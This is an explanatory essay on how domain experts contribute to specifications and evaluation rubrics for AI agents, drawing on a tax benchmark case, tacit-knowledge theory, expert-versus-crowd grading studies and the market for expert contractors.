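# Domain experts as a scarce input to specifications and evaluations for AI agents

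## What domain experts contribute to an agent's specification and tests

The OECD describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy to reach specific goals. They carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as files, browsers or business software. Companies now give agents professional work, such as preparing a tax return or explaining a bank's sales figures. An agent needs instructions for doing this work, and its developers need tests that show whether it did the work well. Much of the knowledge behind both has to come from domain experts, people with professional training or experience in that work.

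The instructions form a specification, a written statement of how the agent should behave, including its rules and their exceptions. One common way to package part of a specification is a skill. In Agent Skills, an open format created by the AI developer Anthropic, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, where useful, scripts, templates and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and short description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens the other files as needed. Whoever writes a skill therefore has to know both the procedure and when to use it, because the agent won't read the procedure unless it matches the task to the skill's description.

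An evaluation is a set of tasks with a method for scoring how well a system does them. Scoring is easiest for software, where a program can run the agent's code and check the result. A letter of tax advice can't be checked this way, so evaluators of such work usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria (often weighted) for scoring one piece of work. Each criterion is a checkable statement that the work either meets or doesn't. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call yes-or-no criteria "atomic" because the grader decides only whether something is true of the work, not to what degree.

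A person or a language model, called a model grader, may score the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes human grading as the gold standard for quality, but expensive, slow and often dependent on access to experts. Model graders are faster, but developers have to calibrate them against human judgements first.

The specification that guides an agent and the rubric used to grade it rest on the same knowledge of what good work is. If an adviser must always do something, the rule belongs in the specification and a check for it belongs in the rubric. Writing the check often exposes a gap in the rule. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret it differently for an unusual case. Writing a test forces them to settle on one interpretation. Anthropic's standard for a good test task is that two domain experts, working independently,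 would agree on whether an answer passes.

### A condo sale, from client's question to criterion

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a family of benchmarks for professional work. Its tax edition, released in October 2026, includes a case that shows how an expert's judgement ends up in both the specification and the tests. A client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024. She was planning to sell it and asked which of two closing dates, October 2026 or January 2027, would leave her with the smaller tax bill.

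The main question was whether Anna could exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from taxable income. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home* requires a seller to have owned and lived in the home for at least 24 months of the five years ending on the date of sale. Suppose Anna had lived in the condo without a break since before October 2021. She would then have about 34 months of residence in the five years before an October 2026 closing, and about 31 before a January 2027 closing. Both meet the 24-month requirement, as the agent correctly told her.

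Each month of delay removes a month of Anna's residence from the window, and she adds none because she lives elsewhere. Around the end of August 2027, she will have fewer than 24 months of residence in the window and could lose the exclusion. The agent didn't mention this deadline. The model Astra missed it in all five attempts, while Opus identified it every time.

A tax professional would bring up August 2027 even though Anna had not asked about it, because sales fall through, closings get delayed, and a client already weighing two dates is evidently willing to wait. A careful one would also ask about two facts that could change the advice. If Anna has been on qualified extended duty in the uniformed services, the Foreign Service or the intelligence community, she may be able to suspend the five-year period for up to ten years. If she excluded the gain on another home in the previous two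 years, she generally cannot use the exclusion.

Turned into a line of a specification, the professional's habit might read as follows (the wording here and in the criterion below is illustrative, not Surge AI's):

> When a client asks whether a home sale qualifies for the exclusion, first ask about any extended duty that could suspend the five-year period and any exclusion claimed on another home in the past two years. Then tell the client the last closing date that would still qualify, even if every date the client proposes is earlier.

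The matching criterion in the rubric is much narrower:

> The advice warns Anna that she could lose the exclusion if the sale closes after August 2027.

The specification line has to work for clients its author will never meet, so it is general and includes exceptions. The criterion concerns one client and contains the answer, so that a grader with no tax training can apply it. If the expert had written only that the advice "mentions relevant deadlines", every grader would need to know which deadlines are relevant.

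One missing sentence can make an attempt fail. Surge AI passes an attempt only if it satisfies at least 95% of the task's criteria, so an agent that misses one criterion fails any task with fewer than twenty.

Anthropic advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, but Anna's question contained no hint of a third date. The only defence for failing an agent that omits the date is that a request for professional advice brings professional standards with it. Chen and colleagues use the term "implicit-expectation" for rubrics that cover what users expect but never state. The defence holds only as far as practitioners agree on the expectation. If half of all tax advisers would have answered Anna's question without mentioning the third date, the criterion would measure its author's preference.

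The expert here supplied a judgement about what this client needed to hear. Astra applied the residence rule correctly to both dates, so a missing tax rule cannot explain the omission. Its answers lacked that judgement, while Opus's answers showed it without any special instruction. The specification line may be redundant for Opus, but its developers still need the criterion because they would have no other way of knowing whether it is.

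Surge AI sells expert labour and training data, so it has a commercial interest in tests that today's models fail. The best model in the tax edition passed 10.8% of the time, but that figure partly reflects the 95% threshold and doesn't measure how much of the work was useful. The company also chose Anna's case for display from a benchmark of 50 assignments, so the case shows how this sort of omission happens but not how often.

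The company's account of how it builds the tasks gives an idea of how much expert work goes into a criterion. Tax professionals turn situations from practice into assignments, write the supporting records, work out the expected outcome and draft the grading criteria. Each task then goes through three layers of expert review. The materials are deliberately untidy, and writing them requires knowing where discrepancies would turn up in a business's records. In one assignment, a client believes the business operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in the files shows its crews working in five states.

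### Tacit knowledge

Anna's deadline is easy to state once somebody asks for it, but other professional knowledge is harder to get at because the person who has it cannot say what it consists of. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist may not know how he keeps his balance, or may be entirely wrong about it, and still ride perfectly well.

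Polanyi explained this by saying that a person can be aware of a thing either by attending to it directly or by relying on it while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments, which he notices only through their result. If he attended to the adjustments instead, he would ride worse. In this account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot name the particulars they rely on.

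The same holds for judgement. People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say which features they recognise it by. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought these lists were useless to medical students who had not learned to apply them at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. Diagnosticians keep improving for years afterwards by learning things from practice that are not in the textbooks.

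People can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi argued that this works because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher was unable to say. A written specification depends on its reader in the same way. An instruction to "flag anything unusual in the ledger" contains almost none of an auditor's knowledge of what is unusual. An agent may be able to fill the gap from its training, but rereading the instruction will not show whether it can.

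Polanyi thought some tacit knowledge could be recovered. He described experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. Once someone had identified the syllables, people could readily observe them. In another experiment, subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel, so questioning them would not have helped. Elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting an expert to make tacit knowledge explicit, may work for knowledge like the syllables but is unlikely to work for knowledge like the twitch.

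In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe an agent they built to help bank managers review their staff's performance. The agent had all the relevant data, and its reasoning steps ran without error. But when a manager asked why one region had reached only 80% of its deposit target, the agent repeated the figure, added some others that were low, and recommended improving them. The manager wanted a cause, such as too few customer visits in a segment that new competitors had entered. Nobody had specified which causes the agent should look for. Experts knew, but when asked how they could tell what lay behind a low completion rate, they would say "I just see the pattern."

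### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers first ran into this difficulty with expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, typically by applying many if-then rules. Witteman and Krol recount that proponents in the 1960s offered these systems as a solution to the scarcity of human expertise. Experts were expensive or hard to find, while a computer would not get tired or bored. In their view, someone only had to collect the experts' rules.

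The "knowledge engineer" had the job of getting experts' knowledge into a program. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum divided this work into acquiring the expert's knowledge, representing it in the program, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Later writers credit him with calling acquisition the bottleneck. The idea was that a program performed well mainly because of its specialised knowledge, so the field's progress depended on how fast engineers could get that knowledge from experts and turn it into rules.

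Engineers could not quickly turn an expert's knowledge into rules. The engineer usually knew little about the subject, and the expert knew little about programming. After the two talked, the engineer would write some rules and run them on sample cases, and the expert would review the conclusions and object to one. Often the objection revealed an exception that had not come up in conversation. The engineer added it and then had to check that the new rule did not interfere with the old ones, which became harder as the number of rules grew. On early systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, engineer and expert worked closely together over long periods.

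Better software did not remove the difficulty of acquiring expert knowledge. EMYCIN was MYCIN with the medical knowledge taken out, so developers could reuse its reasoning program for other subjects. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* reviews two systems that developers built this way after interviewing an expert. One of the systems advised engineers on choosing a method of structural analysis. Although the reasoning program already existed, the paper still describes a "well-known and crucial bottleneck" in acquiring the knowledge.

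*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of knowledge acquisition methods, found that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solved problems. Such accounts can be wrong even when the expert is skilled, like Polanyi's cyclist, who rides well but has a mistaken theory of balance. The review concluded that no single technique was best in every case.

A modern language model already has textbook knowledge and takes instructions in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate an expert's remarks into formal rules any longer. But the model may lack experience. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) compares current agents to a mathematical genius working out a tax return from first principles, when most people would rather hire someone who had filed thousands of them. Anthropic also reports that non-programmers can create and test a first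 skill in under 30 minutes. That contrasts sharply with the old expert systems, but it measures how long it takes to produce a file, not how much of the person's knowledge the file contains.

### What "scarce" means

Stefik and Conway (1982) observed in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* that the usual way of building expert systems assumed that the knowledge existed, that the builders could find an expert who had it, and that the expert could put it into words with an engineer's help. Their work at Xerox on methods for designing computer chips had given them reason to doubt all of these assumptions. There is no expert to hire if the knowledge does not exist yet. Even when it does, people who call expertise scarce may mean any of three different things.

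Calling domain experts scarce may mean that few people are qualified. In one task from Surge AI's benchmark, an agent must reconcile a household's Polish employment and property records with cryptocurrency exchange exports and wallet histories. Not many accountants could write that task or check the answer. Offering more money may attract those who could, but it cannot quickly increase their number.

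People who call experts scarce may mean that an hour of an expert's time costs a lot. Experienced tax directors, for example, are not especially rare, but their clients pay well for the same hours. A developer can solve this problem with a budget large enough to match that pay.

People who call experts scarce may mean that expert knowledge is slow to extract. An expert who is available and affordable can still need many hours to produce one dependable rule or criterion because, as Polanyi argued and knowledge engineers found, experts know more than they can easily put into words.

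If each finished test task takes *h* hours of expert time, including review, and each hour costs *p*, then *N* tasks cost *N* × *h* × *p*. If *E* qualified people can each spare *H* hours, they can finish at most *E* × *H* / *h* tasks, whatever the budget. A lower hourly price reduces the total cost but doesn't change the maximum number of tasks. Halving *h* halves the cost and doubles the maximum, provided that the quicker tasks are as good as the slow ones.

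## When experts are needed, and how their judgements differ from crowd workers'

A developer can save expert hours by giving some of the work to other people. The usual substitutes are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform and are not selected for professional knowledge of the subject. Lay users, who use a professional service but have no training in the profession, can also help.

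Writing criteria and grading against them are separate jobs, and a task may need experts for only one. Any reader could check whether an answer warns Anna about August 2027, but putting that warning in the rubric took knowledge of tax practice. Researchers have often compared experts with other people as graders of the same material, but rarely as writers of criteria, so advice on who should write criteria rests on much less evidence.

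### Grading translations

The most detailed comparison comes from machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest between translation systems and, to save money, has relied on researchers and crowd workers to rate the entries. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) hired professional translators to regrade entries from the 2020 contest. For both English to German and Chinese to English, the professionals graded ten translations of the same news stories, including some by human translators. The machine systems are long out of date, but the findings about the graders remain useful.

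Six professionals worked on each language pair, with the whole document in view. They marked the errors in each segment (roughly a sentence), up to the five worst, instead of giving an overall score. They labelled each error with a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. A major error was a mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error was a small imperfection, and a neutral mark recorded a personal preference.

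Each major error added 5 points to a segment's score and each minor error added 1, so lower scores were better. Minor punctuation errors added only 0.1, because they rarely affect meaning and software can easily fix them, and neutral marks added nothing. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors scored 25. A sentence with a serious mistranslation, a slightly awkward phrase and a stray comma would score 6.1. The researchers had tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems. Three professionals graded every segment, and the researchers averaged their scores.

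The researchers also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from six other professionals. With these ratings, readers can compare the two groups of graders on the same scale. Several translations changed places dramatically:

| Translation | Original WMT rating | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, a human translation | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
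| Chinese to English, VolcTrans (machine) | 1st of 9 | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP (machine) | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| English to German, a paraphrased human translation | 10th of 10 | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

In Chinese to English, the original raters were crowd workers who compared each entry with a reference translation. They ranked one of the two human translations last of the ten entries, while professionals ranked it second, behind the other human translation. THUNLP had the crowd's highest average rating on the 0–6 scale but came seventh with both groups of professionals. The crowd's average ratings differed little, ranging from 4.83 to 5.11. On the same scale, professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine translation 4.03.

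The original English to German raters were researchers and translators, so only the separate 0–6 rating shows what crowd workers thought of those entries. The crowd workers agreed with the professionals that two ordinary human translations were the best. Linguists had made a third human translation by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. The crowd wrongly ranked it below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate. But the researchers and translators in the original evaluation had ranked the same text last, so having some expertise in the field did not guarantee that raters would recognise its quality.

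Noise may explain part of the crowd workers' poor results, since each segment got one crowd rating and three professional ones. The study also uses the professionals' error marks as its standard, so it can't prove that the professionals were right. Still, both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine one without knowing which were human, and this is the best sign that their judgements were right.

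Freitag and colleagues argue that when machine translation was poor, inexperienced people could tell good systems from bad with quick ratings. As systems improve, the differences between them become smaller than the raters' own inconsistencies. As agents improve, fewer people will likewise probably be able to tell which of two good drafts is better. But professional grading takes a lot of labour. The researchers estimated that approximating their full ranking would take about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

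Professionals may do better than crowd workers because they know more or because they take more care. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) came closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Microsoft had claimed that its Chinese-to-English system matched human translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Toral and his colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology to rank a human translation against Microsoft's and Google's. On a scale computed from those rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's. The researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant.

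The professionals also agreed with each other more. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects the agreement rate (the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict) for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa was 0.254 for the professional translators and 0.130 for the researchers. Both figures are low, and the panel had only five people. The researchers were not careless outsiders, but they still saw less of the difference than the translators did.

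Experts can also miss translation errors if the task hides the context they need. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues asked professional translators which of two versions better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese text. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. Given whole documents, they chose the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. In one article, the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, an inconsistency that a grader who sees one sentence at a time can't notice.

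### Grading conversations and short texts

Crowd workers also tend to give higher ratings than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Experts, crowd workers and language models rated the support using four schemes with 21 measures in total, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Crowd workers' average ratings were higher than experts' on 18 of the 21 measures.

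The crowd workers agreed only weakly with the experts. Median agreement across the measures, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the figures in its results table is 0.33.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other.

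One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts read this as dismissing the other person's feelings, because it treated a particular trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others took it for validation, encouragement to say more, or a show of understanding. Averaging several crowd ratings didn't eliminate the difference, and neither did the hour of training that workers on one of the datasets received.

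The experts' ratings may not be the right target, however. For nine of the measures, the people seeking support had also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine, crowd workers came closer than experts to those ratings, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowd workers' and the support seekers' ratings, which would exaggerate their agreement. Ordinary people may also be better judges of what comforts other ordinary people. Developers should ask counsellors whether a reply follows good counselling practice, but only the person who received it can tell them whether it helped that person feel better.

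Carelessness explains some of what looks like a lack of expertise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 14 text-classification tasks from published political science, such as deciding whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models using the same written rules. Agreement with the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two graders), was 0.199 for the crowd workers and 0.329 for the models. The models came closer to the students in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both alpha values are lower than they would be on ordinary material, because half the texts in the comparison were ones on which the models had disagreed most.

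For two of the tasks, the researchers also recruited specialists with doctorates and relevant experience. On texts that were clear cases for the models, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time, as did the PhD students. Crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. Since students outside the specialism labelled these texts as well as the specialists did, the crowd workers' low agreement is more likely due to inattention or a poor grasp of the rules than to a lack of special knowledge.

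On the contested texts, the specialists' agreement with each other fell to 60%. Crowd workers matched the specialists 66% of the time, more often than the students or the models (both 56%). This suggests that expertise did little to settle the contested texts, but ten texts per task are too few to count as evidence that crowds are better at hard cases.

Clearer rules helped more. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, classifying advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Crowd workers also agreed more with each other, but their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could have been chance. Unclear rules can therefore make a task seem to need experts.

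For some work, the choice of grader makes almost no difference. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They then trained or prompted other models with each set of labels and tested those models against a separate set prepared by two experienced annotators. In the easier task, a label gave only the topic, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The best model they trained scored 85.6 out of 100 with the crowd's labels and 86.4 with the expert's.

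The harder task also asked for the exact words that named the thing under review. This modest increase in difficulty was enough to separate groups that had looked interchangeable. The same model scored 65.5 with the crowd's labels, 69.3 with the students' and 71.5 with the expert's. The crowd's labels gave the worst result with all four methods. Crowd workers had often marked too many words or broken a phrase into pieces. The expert's lead is somewhat less convincing because this "expert" was a single PhD student who revised existing labels that he or she had helped to curate.

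Crowd workers are no longer clearly cheaper than language models. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 for three people to label a sentence. They estimated $0.36 for an expensive commercial model and at most a quarter of a cent for a model on their own hardware. Both studies that measured agreement directly found that language models agreed with the more qualified graders more than crowd workers did. Developers now more often have to choose between experts and a model, rather than between experts and a crowd.

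### Who should write the criteria

Even competent graders can misjudge answers when their criteria are poor. In a small test reported in *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the better of two answers 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-written ones. This result doesn't show which humans should write the rubrics.

Few datasets allow a direct comparison of experts and non-experts, because the two groups usually write for different problems. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for example, uses one collection of rubrics for everyday requests and another that experts wrote for problems in mathematics and the sciences. The expert rubrics are longer, averaging 18 criteria against 10.4. But science problems may need more criteria whoever writes the rubric, so the difference is weak evidence of how experts and non-experts differ.

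In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same problems. They recruited five registered dietitians, five licensed mathematics teachers and ten lay users. Five of the lay users had received professional nutrition advice, and the other five had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The study also included five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The dietitians averaged twelve years' experience and the teachers eight, but none had written criteria for a language model before.

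Each field had three tasks, including advice for a person with Crohn's disease and a hint for a student stuck on an equation. Participants first read the request and wrote criteria for a good answer, which took about ten minutes per task. They then read three answers from different models and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria. The five models went through the same two steps with minimal instructions.

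The groups wrote noticeably different things about the same task:

| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in detail and explain its potential impact |
| Advise on weight loss | Leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
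| Respond to an algebra mistake | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions that re-teach it | Use suitable notation and show the calculations step by step |

The model's criterion on weight loss is sensible, but only a grader who already knows which diets are harmful can apply it. The dietitian's criterion names the diets to leave out. The experts also asked for things the request hadn't mentioned. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians each wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that required follow-up questions, for instance about a person's dietary history. The lay users and the models wrote none, and the lay users wrote nothing about diet safety at either stage.

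Seeing the answers changed the criteria people wrote, a common effect known as criteria drift. One answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian responded with a criterion that ruled both out. The models did not flag the problem. Their new criteria mostly described features that the answers already had, so a rubric built this way could reward an answer's mistakes. Models and experts sometimes wrote opposing criteria. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. In mathematics, a model's criterion required the remaining steps of a solution, while a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first.

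Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores, so the experts' rubrics were not necessarily better. A precise criterion can still be wrong, and the study did not check rules such as one dietitian's formula for how much a person with Crohn's disease should drink. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other. One teacher said that an explanation should not describe what the discriminant of a quadratic equation does, while another asked for its implications. The five models all dated from 2024 or earlier and received only basic instructions, so current models with better prompts might write much stronger criteria. The study had five experts in each field, so it is better evidence of how experts' criteria can differ than of how often they do.

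There is also a good case for involving lay users. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or about whether a client would understand the advice. The lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about layout and 0.6 about ease of understanding. They asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. Dietitians may not notice that a meal plan is hard to follow because they can follow it easily themselves.

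After reading the answers, the dietitians caught up and wrote more criteria about ease of understanding than the lay users did, an average of 4.2. So experts can spot these problems when they see a bad example, but they may not think of them beforehand. Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, so they were not typical of all clients, and people with less schooling might have found other obstacles.

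Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any answers, then return to review some answers if the budget allows. Lay users would contribute during ordinary usability tests, where their comments add little cost, and models would write routine checks that an answer covers everything in the request. Nobody has yet tried this arrangement, but it fits the evidence on grading because it draws on professionals' knowledge for the criteria and asks the people who must live with the advice whether they can use it.

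### Deciding whether a job needs experts

A developer can decide whether to use experts by considering whether a non-expert could check the answer, how subtle the likely errors are, and how much harm a missed error would do.

A non-expert can often check an answer once an expert has written down what it must contain, as in the criteria about August 2027 and ketogenic diets. The expert then spends time once per task instead of once per attempt, which matters when a developer runs the same test on every new version of an agent. Other work can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can list in advance all the ways a translation might go wrong, so somebody who knows both languages has to read it.

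Errors are subtle when a bad answer looks like a good one to an outsider. Astra's answers to Anna were correct about both dates she proposed, and a client would have had no reason to think anything was missing. An outsider could more easily catch a restaurant review labelled "positive" even though the diner hated the food. Errors can also become subtler as agents improve, so a crowd that is good enough to grade an agent that makes crude mistakes may be useless for grading its successor.

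The cost of a missed error determines how much a better grader is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answers contain a serious error, that non-experts miss 40 more of every hundred such errors than experts do, and that expert grading costs an extra $50 per answer. In every hundred answers, non-experts would then miss two more errors than experts, and catching those two would cost $5,000. Expert grading would pay for itself if each missed error did more than $2,500 of damage. If Anna lost the exclusion on a $250,000 gain and paid 15% tax on it, she would owe $37,500. In an evaluation, the damage may extend beyond one client, because a developer who misses the error may release an agent that repeats it.

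When the answers to these questions are unclear, a developer can settle them with a small trial in which at least two experts and several non-experts grade the same few dozen pieces of work, including some easy ones to expose careless graders. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing other graders with the level of agreement among experts, since perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard. If the non-experts agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, they can probably take over the grading. If the experts disagree widely, the developer should clarify the criteria before paying for more experts.

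## Finding, vetting and paying experts

A developer who needs experts first has to decide who counts as one. Most projects set a minimum amount of experience. OpenAI required four years in the occupation for *GDPval* (2025), and ByteDance required three for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Scale AI's *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, defines an expert more loosely, as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. Its experts worked only on subjects they knew, but they did not have to be specialists in them. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "expert-written" whether a practitioner wrote the rubric.

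Developers then look for candidates, usually through a supplier. The engineers who wrote tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, came from Toptal, a freelance network with more than 30,000 members. ByteDance recruited through open registration, vendors and referrals from existing experts. Referrals can reach people who ignore job adverts, but colleagues who trained together may share habits. Large law firms provided some of the lawyers for *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and much of the work was unpaid.

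A job advert that states the required qualifications can also give applicants a reason to exaggerate theirs. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) sought computer scientists who had a PhD or were studying for one. It left this requirement out of its advert on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and asked about education in the screening questions instead.

### Screening and the paid trial

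Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of experts, described in *The AI Productivity Index* (Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) how it hired for its own benchmark, APEX, which covers the work of bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. Candidates from its platform first had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who knew their field and could reason and communicate well then took a paid test of one to two hours, in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave contracts to those who passed. The number of experts grew from 76 to 137 as the benchmark's hidden test set doubled to 400 cases, and their average experience stayed above seven years.

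ByteDance gave candidates an exam in their field and then a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior specialist reviewed each trial and, if it fell short, sent it back for revision or rejected it.

Each of these screens can let the wrong person through. A licence and ten years' experience don't show that a lawyer has handled the kind of case in the benchmark, or handled one recently. An examination mostly tests textbook knowledge, which language models can already supply. Interviews favour people who talk well about their work, so the banking experts who told Yu and Zhao that they "just see the pattern" might have failed one.

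The trial is the only screen that tests the actual job. A tax adviser with twenty years' experience may still write a criterion as vague as "the advice is thorough". But a trial of an hour or two can't show how someone will perform on a long assignment. Each task in *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in consulting, finance and science, took its writer about 10 to 20 hours. A candidate may also use a chatbot during the trial, and the result depends on the reviewer's standards.

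*ExpertCrowd-SWE* suggests how much can go wrong after vetting. Thirty-nine experts helped write its tasks, but all 100 tasks in the final version came from 17 of them. The recorded reasons for rejection include four reference solutions that nobody had tested, three sets of checks that were weak, broken or based only on opinion, and three tasks or codebases that were too small. These are mostly mistakes in building or checking a test, which even a good engineer can make. Some of the other 22 experts may have written sound tasks that the organisers didn't select, so the figures don't give a failure rate.

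Before anyone built a full task, the organisers also asked for a short draft that named the codebase, the request to the agent and the planned checks. This lets a reviewer spot an unworkable idea before the expert has spent hours on it.

After hiring experts, Mercor checked in with them throughout the project, gave them feedback and removed those who underperformed. At ByteDance, senior experts spot-checked about 30% of tasks. ByteDance also limited each expert to three tasks, while *ProfBench* set the limit at five. These limits stop one person's preferences from dominating a benchmark, but they require more hiring. With a limit of three, a benchmark of 1,346 tasks needs at least 449 experts.

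### The market in late 2026

The main suppliers are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). They recruit professionals as contractors and sell the resulting work to AI developers. Pay varies enormously:

| Work | Hourly pay | When advertised or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Startup chief executives and venture capital partners, for Surge AI | up to $1,000 | November 2025 |
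| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | October 2026 |
| Geophysicist writing and reviewing benchmarks, for Mercor | $80–90 | December 2026 |
| Computer scientists with or near a PhD, through Upwork | $30–40 | March 2026 |
| Tagging Instagram videos, for Mercor | $21, then $16 | November 2025 |

The top figure comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The attorneys' rate is from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the geophysicist's is from AITraining.jobs' job listing *Geophysics Expert*. Advertised maximums are weak evidence of what most people earn.

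Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, but that seems to be the size of its pool, not the number working. Slashdot's summary put Mercor's payments to contractors at over $1.5 million a day, and Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*, also citing Bloomberg, put them at more than $2 million. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 to $470 per person per week. A civil rights attorney on $400 an hour would earn that in about an hour, so the average contractor must be working few hours, earning a much lower rate, or both.

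It is hard to say whether rates have risen overall. In November 2025, Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, compared with the $400 offered to attorneys in October 2026. But these are different jobs, possibly from different recruiters, so the gap doesn't show that pay rose in any one profession. Pay has clearly fallen for some existing work. In November 2025, Mercor ended the video-tagging project and invited its roughly 5,000 workers to do the same job for 24% less, a rate below California's minimum wage.

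Experts can be scarce in one profession and plentiful in another. Developers may struggle to get an hour from a specialist doctor while thousands of writers compete for each batch of tasks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in their spare time.

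### Working conditions

The fullest first-hand account of this work is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine and based on interviews with more than 30 workers. A Chinese article from October 2026, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), is a translation of it with the same workers and quotations, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

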